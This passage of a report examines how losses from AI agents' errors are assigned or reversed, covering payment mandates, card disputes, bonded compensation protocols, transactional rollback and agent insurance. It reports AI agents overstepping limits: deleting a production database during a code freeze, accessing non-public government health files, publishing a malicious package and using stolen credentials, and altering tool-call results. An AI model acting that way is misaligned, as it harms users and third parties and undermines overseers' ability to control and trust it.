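| American Express Intent Intelligence | instruction and limits | before the agent buys | shows whether the order broke a limit |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | cardholder, instruction, dealings with the shop | from instruction to purchase | also shows how the order came about |
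| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | request and approval, with signatures | when the user asks and approves | shows that nobody changed the text |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | agent's identity and permissions | when the agent deals with the shop | shows that the agent was genuine |

### A valid order for shoes that Joan hates

Suppose Joan signs the instruction "running shoes under $120" with her fingerprint. Her agent orders a pair for $115 from a shop on her list. She hates the shoes because they are bright orange and the soles are too stiff for her.

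The signed record shows that Joan, or somebody who could pass her fingerprint check, approved this instruction, and that the wording hasn't changed since. Together with the shop's order record, it shows that the agent bought running shoes and spent $5 less than the limit. If Joan claimed that she had never authorized the agent to buy anything, she would probably lose the dispute because of this evidence.

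Joan's actual complaint is that the agent chose badly, and the record can't show whether it did. Wagman points out that a signature doesn't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in her interest or was free of outside incentives. The agent might have ignored a grey pair at $95 that Joan would have loved. The mandate would be the same whether it did so because the orange pair had better reviews or because the shop selling that pair paid the agent's provider a commission.

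Even the price limit can be unclear. If the shop adds $9 for delivery, the total is $124, and the record doesn't show whether Joan's $120 limit included delivery. In *Inside agentic commerce*, Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026) use the example of a customer who asks for blue pants "under $50 shipped", which makes clear that the limit includes delivery. But they mention that an agent using the British meaning of "pants" might order underwear.

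Wagman wants mandates to include more of the user's wishes, such as her priorities and when the agent must ask her first. Joan could add "no bright colors" and "ask me before buying anything I can't return". The second condition would be especially useful because it is easy to check, and it would let her return anything the agent bought without asking if she disliked it for a reason she hadn't mentioned. But she can't list everything, and the longer the list gets, the less work the agent saves her.

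Etailment reports that in an August survey of 1,000 US adults by the payment company NMI, 60 percent worried that an agent would spend too much and 58 percent worried that it would buy the wrong item. A recorded limit deals well with the first worry, but it deals with the second only if the user described the item precisely and somebody compares that description with the cart.

For the orange shoes, the signed record mostly helps the shop, which delivered what the agent ordered and can now show that the order matched Joan's own instruction. Her best chance of a refund is still the shop's return policy or its goodwill. The consultant Matt Maher said at a June conference that if his agent bought him an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would probably complain to the Gap and expect a refund, whatever the terms and conditions were (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for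 them*).

### The American Express promise

In April 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection. The company will "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, provided that the customer authorized the agent, the agent is registered, and it sent American Express the instruction the customer approved. This would change who bears the loss, whereas most of the systems described so far only supply evidence.

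American Express' *The next generation of commerce* gives the main conditions for a claim. Eligible errors include purchases that deviate from the instruction the customer approved. The customer must first start a return with the shop, if possible. American Express may refuse a claim if the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify, such as one that used the words "best" or "really nice".

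The table applies these conditions to four orders. The results are estimates, because American Express had not published its full terms by October.

| Instruction | Order | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| running shoes under $120 | running shoes for $115 that Joan hates | no cover, because the order complies |
| running shoes under $120 | running shoes for $130 | cover, if a return fails |
| running shoes under $120 | hiking boots for $115 | cover, if a return fails |
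| really nice running shoes under $120 | ugly running shoes for $115 | American Express may refuse |

The cover would include the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error. If the shop refused a return, Joan could claim the full $130 for the shoes, not just the $10 above her limit. If it took the shoes back but kept $12 for return shipping, she could probably claim the $12.

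These conditions also limit moral hazard. A customer gets better protection if she writes a precise instruction, and she can't invent a limit afterwards because American Express already has the record. The company covers the errors that are easiest to prove and leaves the customer with those that depend on taste. That may be sensible for a new kind of cover, but people use agents partly so that they can make vague requests.

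The April release leaves open whether American Express will absorb the losses or recover them from someone else. American Express is unusually free to choose because it acts as issuer, network and acquirer. It could require an agent's provider to repay the losses as a condition of registration, which would give the provider a direct reason to prevent errors.

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes American Express as the only card provider currently offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. In October, however, the company was still describing that protection as something it would offer in the future. A customer who lets an agent use her American Express card today may not be covered, particularly if the agent isn't registered.

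### Which reason code fits an agent's mistake?

The other card networks handle complaints about agents through their ordinary dispute procedures and reason codes. Visa's four groups of codes were designed for other problems. If Joan's agent buys the $130 shoes, the case isn't ordinary fraud, because no stranger used her card. Her bank approved the payment correctly, the shop charged the listed price, and the shoes match their description.

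A dispute code for agents' errors would at least let the networks count such cases, but neither American Express's April release nor Mastercard's January article announced one. A new code would not be enough on its own, because a chargeback would still take the money from the shop, which had no way to notice the mistake, and can't take it from the agent's provider, which may have caused it.

Six banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and NatWest, raised this problem in September when they published principles for agents' purchases. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), they warned that dispute processes "do not involve all relevant parties" and that it is unclear who is liable.

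Under Visa's rules on compelling evidence, which had updates due in October 2026, Joan's earlier orders might show that the $130 order came from her account, but they can't show how much she told her agent to spend.

Evidence can still decide who pays when a customer claims she didn't authorize a payment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in 2025 that merchants had no accepted way to prove that a cardholder had authorized an agent's order, so it expected many of them to block agents. A signed instruction could provide that proof, which would leave the loss with the issuer or the cardholder without any change to the rule.

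This makes the records more valuable to merchants than they may first appear, and it explains why American Express promotes its system to them as a way to reduce chargebacks. A record helps a buyer such as Joan when the agent has broken a limit and somebody has agreed to cover that kind of error. Without such an agreement, the merchant may have the best evidence in the case.

### What the bank cannot see

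In November 2026, speakers discussed these disputes at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. They started from the premise that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Joan's bank sees $130 going to a shoe shop but can't tell whether the agent stayed within a $150 limit or exceeded a $120 one.

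The panel also noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, and that an agent with a single shopping task might get more access to a bank account than it needs for the purchase. That extra access increases the possible loss. An agent with a token for one $120 purchase can waste at most $120, while one with Joan's banking password might be able to reach her savings.

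EMVCo, the body that manages the technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework that would give the companies involved in a card payment access to what the consumer authorized the agent to do. The companies don't routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). If the framework works, Joan's bank could at least compare the $130 with the $120.

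An enforcement attorney from New York said at the conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That same week, a senior New York state enforcement attorney warned that an agent's terms of service might not fully protect its maker from lawsuits, and that consumers might bring product liability claims (Hill, 2026, *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers*).

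The argument for putting the loss on the provider is good when the instruction was clear. The provider can add a check of the total against the limit, which the shop and the bank can't do if they never receive the limit. The argument is weaker for the orange shoes, since Joan could have prevented that purchase by mentioning the color. The enforcement attorney's view is only an opinion, and no US rule yet puts the loss on the provider in every such case.

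Wagman doubts that the industry will write one. She thinks private standards work well for identity and payment flows, where everyone gains from compatible systems, but poorly for liability, where each company would prefer that another bear the loss. Courtney Robinson, an executive at the financial data company Akoya, told the June conference that liability was "being negotiated company to company". Such contracts may divide losses sensibly between a bank and an agent's provider, but Joan isn't a party to them and may never learn what they contain.

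### Banks that keep agents out

Some banks are blocking agents rather than waiting for better information. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup made clear that they don't let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorized agents to move clients' money. In November, JPMorgan also began blocking agents from shopping with credit cards its customers had given them, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports.

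Wells Fargo rewrote its terms instead. From November 24, its online agreement treats every transaction started by a customer's agent as authorized by the customer. A similar Chase clause takes effect in January 2027. These terms can't remove a bank's duty under Regulation E to investigate errors that consumers report, but they give the bank another argument that the consumer authorized the payment.

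Blocking agents' purchases prevents disputes, but it also stops purchases that would have gone well. It may also push users toward tokens and recorded approvals, which would leave better evidence than a card number handed to an agent. The new contract terms settle doubtful cases in the bank's favor, as far as the law allows, without improving the evidence.

### Payments without a chargeback

An agent can also pay a website directly, without a card, through the x402 protocol. The site answers a request with a price, and the agent pays, typically in stablecoins, before it receives the data or service. American Express supports the work of the foundation behind x402, so it evidently doesn't see the protocol only as a rival.

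Suppose Joan's agent pays $115 in stablecoins for running shoes and the shop never sends them. She might have the same signed instruction as before, and the shared ledger would show that the money arrived. If she had paid by card, her issuer could have used this evidence in a chargeback, but with stablecoins she can only use it to ask the shop for a refund or to sue.

The record can still be used to block a payment before it is made. If the software that holds Joan's stablecoins refuses any transfer above $120, it will stop a $130 order just as well as a card network could. But it has to catch a mistake before the transfer, because no chargeback is available afterward. Joan also loses protections that the card networks have added beyond what US law requires, such as their promise that a cardholder pays nothing for unauthorized transactions.

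The lack of a chargeback matters less for a single very small payment. If an agent pays five cents for a useless page of data, disputing the payment isn't worth anyone's time. But a faulty agent could buy 10,000 such pages overnight, and Joan would lose $500 in payments that were each too small to dispute. She would have needed a limit on total spending, because a limit of five cents per purchase would have allowed every one of them.

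## Can reversal cover what agents do outside payments?

Reversal can cover some of what agents do outside payments, mainly changes to databases, files and cloud settings that somebody can restore from a saved copy. If the repair is incomplete, the firm that runs the agent can pay for the rest, provided it has set money aside and agreed beforehand how to measure the loss. Researchers have built prototypes that do this, but tested them mostly on simulated tasks and failures.

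### A common way to undo agents' actions

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as roads need traffic lights as well as trained drivers. One of its proposals is "rollback infrastructure", meaning tools that void or undo an agent's actions and a way for people to request this.

They see several uses for reversal. A user could undo what a faulty or hijacked agent had done. The administrator of a message channel could withdraw a malicious message that hijacks each agent it reaches and makes that agent pass it on. Two users could let their agents make a deal that becomes void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

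In Chan and colleagues' examples, whoever runs the service undoes the action, as when a bank voids a fraudulent payment or a social media company takes down a post. They don't propose a central operator. They expect some of the companies that run these services to resist. An online shop can't predict its sales if customers may undo an unknown share of their orders, and somebody has to judge every request. If the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, governments could intervene, as the US did by law for disputed card charges. A company can also start on its own, for example by making it easy to undo an agent's changes to staff pay.

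To limit moral hazard, Chan and colleagues suggest that users might have to pay a premium for access to rollback and bear part of each loss through a deductible or co-payment, as with insurance. They also ask whether access could depend on how reliable the agent is, which would give its developer a more direct reason to improve the agent.

The proposal is a research agenda and leaves most of the details open. One of its examples of an unintended action is an agent that sends out confidential information, and no company can make the recipient forget it. Ding and colleagues, whose survey calls rollback the rarest capability, point out that when an agent acts, the system has to record what a reversal would need. Companies' existing access controls weren't built for rollback and can only allow or refuse a request. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*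 (Tallam, 2026) proposes a control layer that could also pause an action, narrow it or roll it back.

### Which actions can a contract cover?

In July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but only as a matter of goodwill. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, designed a protocol called Recourse that would replace goodwill with a contract. It sorts an agent's actions into three classes before the agent acts:

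- **Reversible** actions have a reliable undo, such as a change to a file whose earlier versions the system keeps. The agent's own software reverses them and nobody needs to file a claim.
- **Compensable** actions can cause a limited loss that agreed evidence can measure and a deposit can cover. Examples are deleting too many records when a backup exists, or changing a cloud setting in a way that runs up a capped bill.
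- **Excluded** actions include leaks of confidential data, transfers that nobody can reverse and physical effects. Recourse doesn't cover them even if a contract sets a payout cap, and Bindschaedler and colleagues want a strict approval step before them.

An action's class depends partly on the circumstances. Deleting a customer record is reversible if the database keeps a complete log of changes, and compensable if the only copy is last night's backup. If there is no copy at all, Recourse would not cover the deletion, because the contract has to include a repair that works.

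Someone therefore has to classify honestly how reversible each of the agent's tools is. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a common format for stating how reversible each tool call is, and it explicitly covers disclosure of information. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, already has labels such as "read-only" and "destructive", but its specification warns against trusting a label unless the label comes from a trustworthy source.

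### The contract and the bond

Suppose Joan now runs a small online shop. She hires a firm, the operator, whose AI agent maintains her customer database, and a hosting company stores the database. Before the agent may delete anything, the operator registers a contract that fixes:

- the kind of action and the part of the database it covers
- the method of repair
- the losses that count, and a formula for the payout with an upper limit
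- the evidence that each side has to provide, and the deadlines
- the bond, a deposit from which the payout comes

In the sample contract for database updates, the payout limit is $1,000 per claim and the bond is $10,000. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, holds the bond and releases it only under the agreed rules. The operator can't refuse to pay a valid claim, and if there isn't one, the money is returned even if Joan objects. Quoine, the Singapore exchange, controlled the accounts when it reversed trades to its own advantage, but neither party here has that kind of control over the bond.

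Before each action, Recourse checks that the backup is recent enough and that the bond covers every open claim plus the new action's maximum payout. If the bond can cover ten claims of up to $1,000 each, an agent with nine open claims may take one more covered action, after which it has to wait for a claim to close or the operator has to add money.

### When the agent deletes too much

Bindschaedler and colleagues use the example of a deletion that removes too much data from Postgres, a common database system. The numbers here are invented, but the steps follow theirs. Joan's operator tells the agent to delete old test accounts. The agent also deletes the records of 1,000 real customers, all within the part of the database that the contract names. The contract pays $2 for each lost customer record and $5 for each minute of downtime.

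The software that connects the agent to the database first issues an effect receipt. This signed record lists the action, its time, and digital fingerprints of the database before and after the action.

A recovery program then restores last night's backup in 40 minutes, bringing back 900 of the 1,000 customers. The other 100 signed up after the backup. The program issues a recovery receipt with these results.

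The formula applies only after the repair. Joan lost 100 records and 40 minutes, so the bond pays her $200 plus $200, or $400. If the contract paid before the repair, the formula would give $2,000 for the deleted records alone. Joan would get the $1,000 maximum, mostly for customer records that were restored within the hour.

How the claim proceeds depends on the evidence and on what the agent did:

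| Joan's claim | Route |
|---|---|
| The host signed the receipt and the formula gives $400 | automatic payment unless somebody objects |
| Only the operator's own software signed the receipt | arbitration |
| The backup was out of date or the repair failed | arbitration |
| Part of the payout depends on somebody's judgment | arbitration |
| The agent deleted records outside the agreed area | excluded |
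| The agent also sent the customer list to a stranger | excluded |

The host's signature matters because the operator could forge a receipt from its own software. A receipt that anyone can check against public records would also qualify for automatic payment. In arbitration, independent jurors decide the case through Kleros, an online service, and can award no more than the contract's limit. The loser pays the winner's fees, which should discourage frivolous objections.

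The two exclusions at the bottom of the table are probably the errors Joan would fear most. Recourse is supposed to stop the agent before it goes outside the agreed area, so if the agent does go outside it, Recourse's check has failed as well as the agent, and Joan loses her cover.

The treatment of a loss above the limit is less clear. In the main test's accounting, the customer receives the maximum and bears the rest, but a separate test treats "out-of-cap loss" as excluded. Joan would want the contract to specify which rule applies, since the difference could be $1,000.

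### Who will challenge a false claim?

A claim can be paid automatically without anyone having checked it. Joan posts a bond of her own with her claim, and the claim succeeds unless somebody challenges it within a set period. The challenger also posts a bond. If the claim proves false, the challenger wins Joan's bond; otherwise, the challenger loses their own.

Let b be the claimant's bond, g the challenger's bond as a multiple of b, and c the cost of inspecting the claim. A challenger who thinks the claim is false with probability p can expect to gain

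p × b − (1 − p) × g × b − c

A challenge is worthwhile if this is more than zero, which happens when p exceeds

p* = (g + c/b) / (1 + g)

Suppose the claimant's bond is $100 and an inspection costs $10. If the challenger has to post an equal bond, g is 1 and p* is 1.1/2, or 0.55, so the challenger has to be at least 55 percent sure that the claim is false. If the challenger has to post half as much, g is 0.5 and p* falls to 0.6/1.5, or 0.40. But a competitor who wanted to delay Joan's honest claim would then risk $50 instead of $100.

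Small claims are the hardest to police. With equal bonds of $20 and the same $10 inspection, p* rises to 0.75. With equal bonds of $1,000, p* drops to about 0.51, but Joan would have to put up $1,000 to claim $400.

The formula also assumes that someone checks the claims. If a $10 inspection shows for certain whether a claim is false, a checker who wins $100 for each false one breaks even when one claim in ten is false. If fewer are false, checking loses money, and an occasional false claim can get through. Base's *bond incentives*, the documentation for a similar dispute system, explains that challengers are rewarded because honest ones could not otherwise afford to check. Recourse doesn't pay anyone to check. In Joan's case the operator has a good reason to do so, since the payout comes from its bond, but an operator that is careless with its agent may be careless with claims too.

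In simulated attacks on the Recourse protocol, challengers caught every inflated claim when challengers were present. When nobody challenged, losses were about five times as high as in the normal case. In another simulation, some challengers colluded, and Recourse wrongly rejected 58 percent of claims.

### Results on a simulated database

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested Recourse on a harness, a program that runs invented agent actions and inserts faults. They compared it with a system that checks permissions before each action and repairs what it can afterwards, but pays no compensation. Across ten randomized versions of the same database test, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by 49.8 percent, plus or minus 12.6 percentage points.

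The results of one set of runs explain where the reduction came from. The units are artificial, with one unit for each deleted row.

| System | Harm done | Repaired | Paid for | Left with the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission check and repair | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Central escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
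| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Recourse left the customer with 2,530 fewer units of harm than the system that only checked and repaired. It prevented 1,332 of those units by blocking some actions, though the table doesn't count the useful work lost by blocking them. Payouts covered the other 1,198 units, which moved the loss to the operator without reducing the damage.

Central escrow, in which one trusted company holds the deposit and applies the same payout rule, left the customer with the same loss as the blockchain version. The blockchain matters only if Joan doesn't trust that company to pay, accept objections or keep its records. Central escrow would be simpler for a customer and an operator who already share a trustworthy platform.

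The harness also assumed better evidence than the prototype can yet produce. In a separate test on real software, the agent worked with a Postgres database, a code repository and a simulated cloud service. Recourse rejected 19 of the 60 attempted actions because they went outside the agreed scope. Everything ran on the operator's own machine and only the operator's software signed the receipts, so under the protocol's rules every resulting claim would have gone to arbitration. Automatic payment would require hosting companies to sign receipts, which the prototype doesn't yet support.

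A $10,000 bond also covers only about ten full claims. In the simulation it could pay for eight failures at once but not for sixteen. A bad software update that affected all of an operator's customers at once could therefore exhaust it. NSCC's guarantee would similarly be at risk if many brokers failed together.

The cost of settling a claim is uncertain because it depends on the network fee. An undisputed claim would cost less than ten cents at the fee measured on a test blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a fee more than 4,000 times higher for one of their estimates, which would raise the cost to $278, far too much for Joan's $400 claim.

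### Holding back what nobody can undo

A payout is less useful than a system that stops the damage in time. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that treats several of an agent's actions as one transaction. Bindschaedler also worked on Atomix, and the Atomix repair method is one of the baselines for Recourse.

In one example, an agent using Atomix books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but it holds the email and reports to the agent only that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email. The hotel may still charge a cancellation fee, which Atomix can't recover and reports to the operator as unresolved.

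Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 cases in which an email should not have gone out. Atomix held back all 500. A system that relied on compensating actions afterwards let 400 through, because an email can't be unsent. Restoring a checkpoint and trying again let 200 through. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email, Atomix let 300 through, so its protection depends heavily on correct classification.

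The advantage was smaller for general recovery. In simulated shop tasks where 30 percent of the agent's calls failed, Atomix finished 17 of 30 cleanly, and the checkpoint method finished 16. Most other methods finished at most two.

Atomix reacts when a task fails, but not when the task does the wrong thing without failing. If Joan's agent deletes 1,000 real customers and reports no error, the transaction completes normally. An operator can add a check before completion, but someone has to write a rule that detects the mistake.

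### A fixed payment for a broken promise

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose paying users when an agent breaks a rule, without measuring the damage. They argue that current remedies are inadequate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms, for example, limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

The agent's provider registers a promise that a computer can check, such as "no deletion without recorded approval", sets a fixed payout and deposits a reserve. While the agent works, the system records each action and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so neither the provider nor the agent can later change the record undetected. This precaution seems sensible, because an investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face found that agents had altered the results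 of their tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed.

A user who finds a violation files a claim and posts a bond, and an independent verifier applies the rule to the record. If the agent broke the promise, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back; otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. A provider that withholds the record for three days loses the claim.

If the payout is $300, Joan gets $300 whether the agent deleted one customer without approval or 1,000. This makes claims quick to settle and, unlike Recourse, doesn't require a separate repair program for every tool. But she gets nothing for a deletion that she approved by mistake, however large her loss. Dishonest users could also trick an agent into a harmless violation and claim the money. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep its promises even when a user tries to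 manipulate it.

| | Atomix | Recourse | Verifiable agent insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to | a failed or abandoned task | a loss that remains after repair | a broken promise |
| User gets | cancellation where possible | repair, then payment up to a limit | a fixed sum |
| Money comes from | – | the operator's bond | the provider's reserve |
| Main weakness | misses mistakes that look like success | needs independent receipts | ignores the size of the loss |

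In tests on three existing sets of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that had one. The figure rose to 79.8 percent after Hua and colleagues made two of the test systems record approvals and other details in a fixed format. Most of the easy detections came from one set in which attackers tried to hijack the agent. In simulated customer service, the system detected only 18 percent of the runs with violations before the change and 60 percent after it.

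The system also raised false alarms in about 7 percent of runs without a violation. In one, a user gave the agent his wife's address and asked it to email her the hotel details. The system flagged this as a violation because her address wasn't on the approved list. Each such error would cost the provider a payout.

The tests also suggest that many agents are too unreliable for such promises. In the customer-service tasks, two small models broke at least one policy in 84 percent of their runs. A stronger model did so in 8 of 60 runs on office tasks. These rates are approximate, because language models did most of the labelling, and people who rechecked 60 runs disagreed with the labels on nine. But a provider that had to pay in even one run out of eight would need very small payouts or very high fees.

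### Would an ordinary insurer take the risk?

Verifiable agent insurance is closer to a warranty than to insurance, because each provider sets aside its own money. An insurer would spread losses across many agents and could charge more for risky ones. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes specialized insurer agents that post a deposit for other agents in return for premiums and private access to those agents' records. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes that an underwriter assess a job before the agent receives the customer's money. In a simplified simulation, this approach reduced users' losses, but better protection for users put more strain on the underwriter or made business harder for merchants.

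The insurers AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI-related liabilities from standard corporate policies, according to Afroze in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*. Specialized cover is still scarce, though *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that over 90 percent of business leaders want insurance tailored to advanced AI. Many existing policies neither mention nor exclude agents, so insurers may already be carrying risks they haven't charged for.

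Insurers may also be misjudging those risks. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

Pricing is the main obstacle to insuring agents. Insurers can price car insurance from decades of claims, but they have few comparable records for agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that earlier proposals explain how to settle claims but not how to estimate losses. It tries to estimate them from an agent's recorded behavior, its setting and how much the customer could lose. Signed receipts and repair records could supply some of this information if operators shared them with insurers.

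According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers could offer a single large company billions of dollars of cover by 2030, but only if they work together to make agents safer to insure. The paper also says that agents' abilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability, which would make cover harder to provide.

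## Under what conditions does reversal fail for AI agents?

Most wrong card purchases come close to meeting the conditions for reversal, while a leak of personal records meets hardly any of them. A full reversal needs five:

- an error that somebody can measure
- detection before others act on the result
- an identified party able to pay
- a rule that binds everyone involved
- an effect that somebody can restore or price

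The table applies them to four mistakes by agents working for Joan, a shopper who also owns a small online shop. Her shopping agent breaks a $120 limit by paying $130 for shoes, either by card or in stablecoins. Her shop's agent either deletes the customer database or sends the customers' records to a stranger. The entries are judgments based on the rules for each case, not measured success rates.

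| Condition | Wrong card purchase | Stablecoin payment | Deleted database | Disclosed records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable error | yes, if Joan recorded the limit | yes, if Joan recorded the limit | yes, from the logs | partly, since logs miss later copies |
| Found before others act | usually | rarely | only if somebody notices quickly | rarely |
| Known party able to pay | the shop, or its bank | often nobody | the agent's operator, up to a limit | perhaps Joan's company |
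| Rule binding everyone | covers banks and shop, but not the agent's provider | no | covers only those who signed a contract | no |
| Can be restored or priced | yes | yes, to the cent | yes, with a recent backup | no restoration, and hard to price |

A missing condition usually rules out some remedies but leaves others available. A trade can be voided even if no party can pay compensation, and compensation can be paid long after others have acted on the result.

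The stablecoin payment is one of the hardest losses to recover, although it is the easiest to price. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which sorts agents' actions by whether software can undo them, lists completed financial settlements as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as irreversible if no counter-action exists or if the counter-action costs too much. Neither description quite fits this payment, because the shop could send Joan $130 tomorrow for a small fee, but she has no easy way to make it do so.

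In the case of the leaked records, Joan's company is easy to identify, but no contract binds the stranger who now has them. Her customers are also outsiders, since they never hired the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that such people need their own way to dispute what an agent did, without needing access to the company's internal records. That would help a customer correct a false entry in Joan's database, but it would not make a leaked address private again.

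### Why a wrong price is easier to prove than a misread wish

Anyone can check that $130 exceeds $120. It is harder to prove that an agent misread Joan's wishes, because she has to establish what she wanted at the time, how much of it she conveyed, and what a sensible agent should have inferred about the rest. She may not have known that she disliked orange shoes until she opened the box, and only what she conveyed leaves a record.

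Researchers who test shopping agents avoid this problem by deciding the right answer in advance. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) contains 662 tasks built from real Amazon products. The shopper's request contains some requirements, a profile contains others, and the agent learns the rest only if it asks the right question. Du and colleagues fixed every requirement in code before generating any text, so they could check each choice against those requirements. A bank handling Joan's complaint has no such list to check the agent's choice against.

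The agents also did worst where a bank would have the least evidence. Across seven models, average accuracy was 51.8 percent when the request had at most one implied requirement and 27.2 percent when it had three or more. Adding requirements that the shopper stated outright did not have this effect. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose correctly in 57.1 percent of tasks, and newer models may do better. But if the pattern holds, the typical mistake will be to miss a requirement that the shopper only implied, and Joan can't prove that kind of mistake from her instruction.

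Shoppers also change their minds. In *RealWorldShop*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play customers who reject suggestions or change their budget halfway through. GPT-5 scored 1.62 out of 2 for understanding what the customer needed at each turn, but 1.09 for keeping up with changed requirements. It brought 71 percent of its conversations to a successful decision, the best result among existing systems. Yang and colleagues' purpose-built agent reached 82 percent.

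Another AI model did the scoring, and Yang and colleagues compared its scores with human judgments on 150 conversations. The scores matched exactly in 88 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the question. They differed in at least 3 percent of cases even though the model had the whole conversation and the customer's hidden wishes, which is a warning for anyone who wants to automate such disputes. Suppose a bank screens 10,000 purchases, of which 100 are wrong, with a program that misjudges 3 percent of them. The program would catch 97 of the wrong purchases and flag 297 good ones. The bank could avoid most of these false alarms by reviewing only complaints, but it would then depend on buyers to notice errors and be honest.

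A buyer can prove some misreadings. In 27 of the 69 failed shopping runs that *Shopping Companion* (2026) analyzes, the agent claimed that a product had a feature, such as being pet-safe, without checking. If Joan had asked in writing for a pet-safe product, she could compare her request with the product page. She needs a record of both what she wanted and what the product has, which she is unlikely to have for comfort or style.

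### When others have already acted on the result

*Can You Undo It?* lists three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is undoing the change must be able to write that state back without anybody else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. A backup provides the record, but it doesn't change what outsiders have already seen, received or done.

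Suppose Joan's agent deletes 1,000 customer records at noon and she notices at 5 p.m., after 40 people have placed new orders. If she restores the database from a backup made just before noon, she gets the 1,000 records back but loses the 40 orders. Cancelling only one of two linked trades causes a similar problem.

*Can You Undo It?* tested the same conflict on small files. An agent edited a file, a second writer changed it again, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the second writer's work. A merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, worked better. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two were in separate paragraphs, but it could not resolve overlapping edits.

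Reversing an agent's action can erase data that others have added since, and this loss is easy to miss. In one database test, researchers removed a table that the agent had created, which also erased a row that somebody had added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the old state would not have revealed the loss.

*Can You Undo It?* also rates 536 tools that agents can use on 20 services. It puts 333 in the class meant for read-only tools, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These counts don't show how often agents use each tool. The ratings are drafts, and a coauthor who reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the other 73 tools as harder to undo than the draft did.

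### What nobody could recall in two 2026 incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files without authorization on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

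The agent had also created a small test file on the server. The government could delete that file and fix the weakness, but it could not undo the agent's reading of the other files. OpenAI could delete any copies it held, though Australia would have to inspect OpenAI's systems or trust the company's word that it had done so.

An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government health portal on June 19, Australian time, nearly twelve weeks before the company first warned the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the access by August 12, and the company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10. The agency's staff first saw the email the next afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the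 government had not detected the access on its own before then.

The other incident began when an Anthropic model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public store for code, during a security test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. By then, the package had copied a security company's login credentials, and the model had used them to enter more of the company's systems.

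Removing the package stopped further downloads, and the company could replace its credentials to block further access. Neither step undid the 15 runs or the access that had already happened.

Both incidents show that a system that relies on complaints can fail because victims may not notice the harm. A buyer can see that the shoes are wrong, and a trader can see a bad price on a statement, but someone whose data has been copied still has the data, so nothing appears to be missing. By September, according to The Next Web, OpenAI and Anthropic had discovered their agents' breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection.

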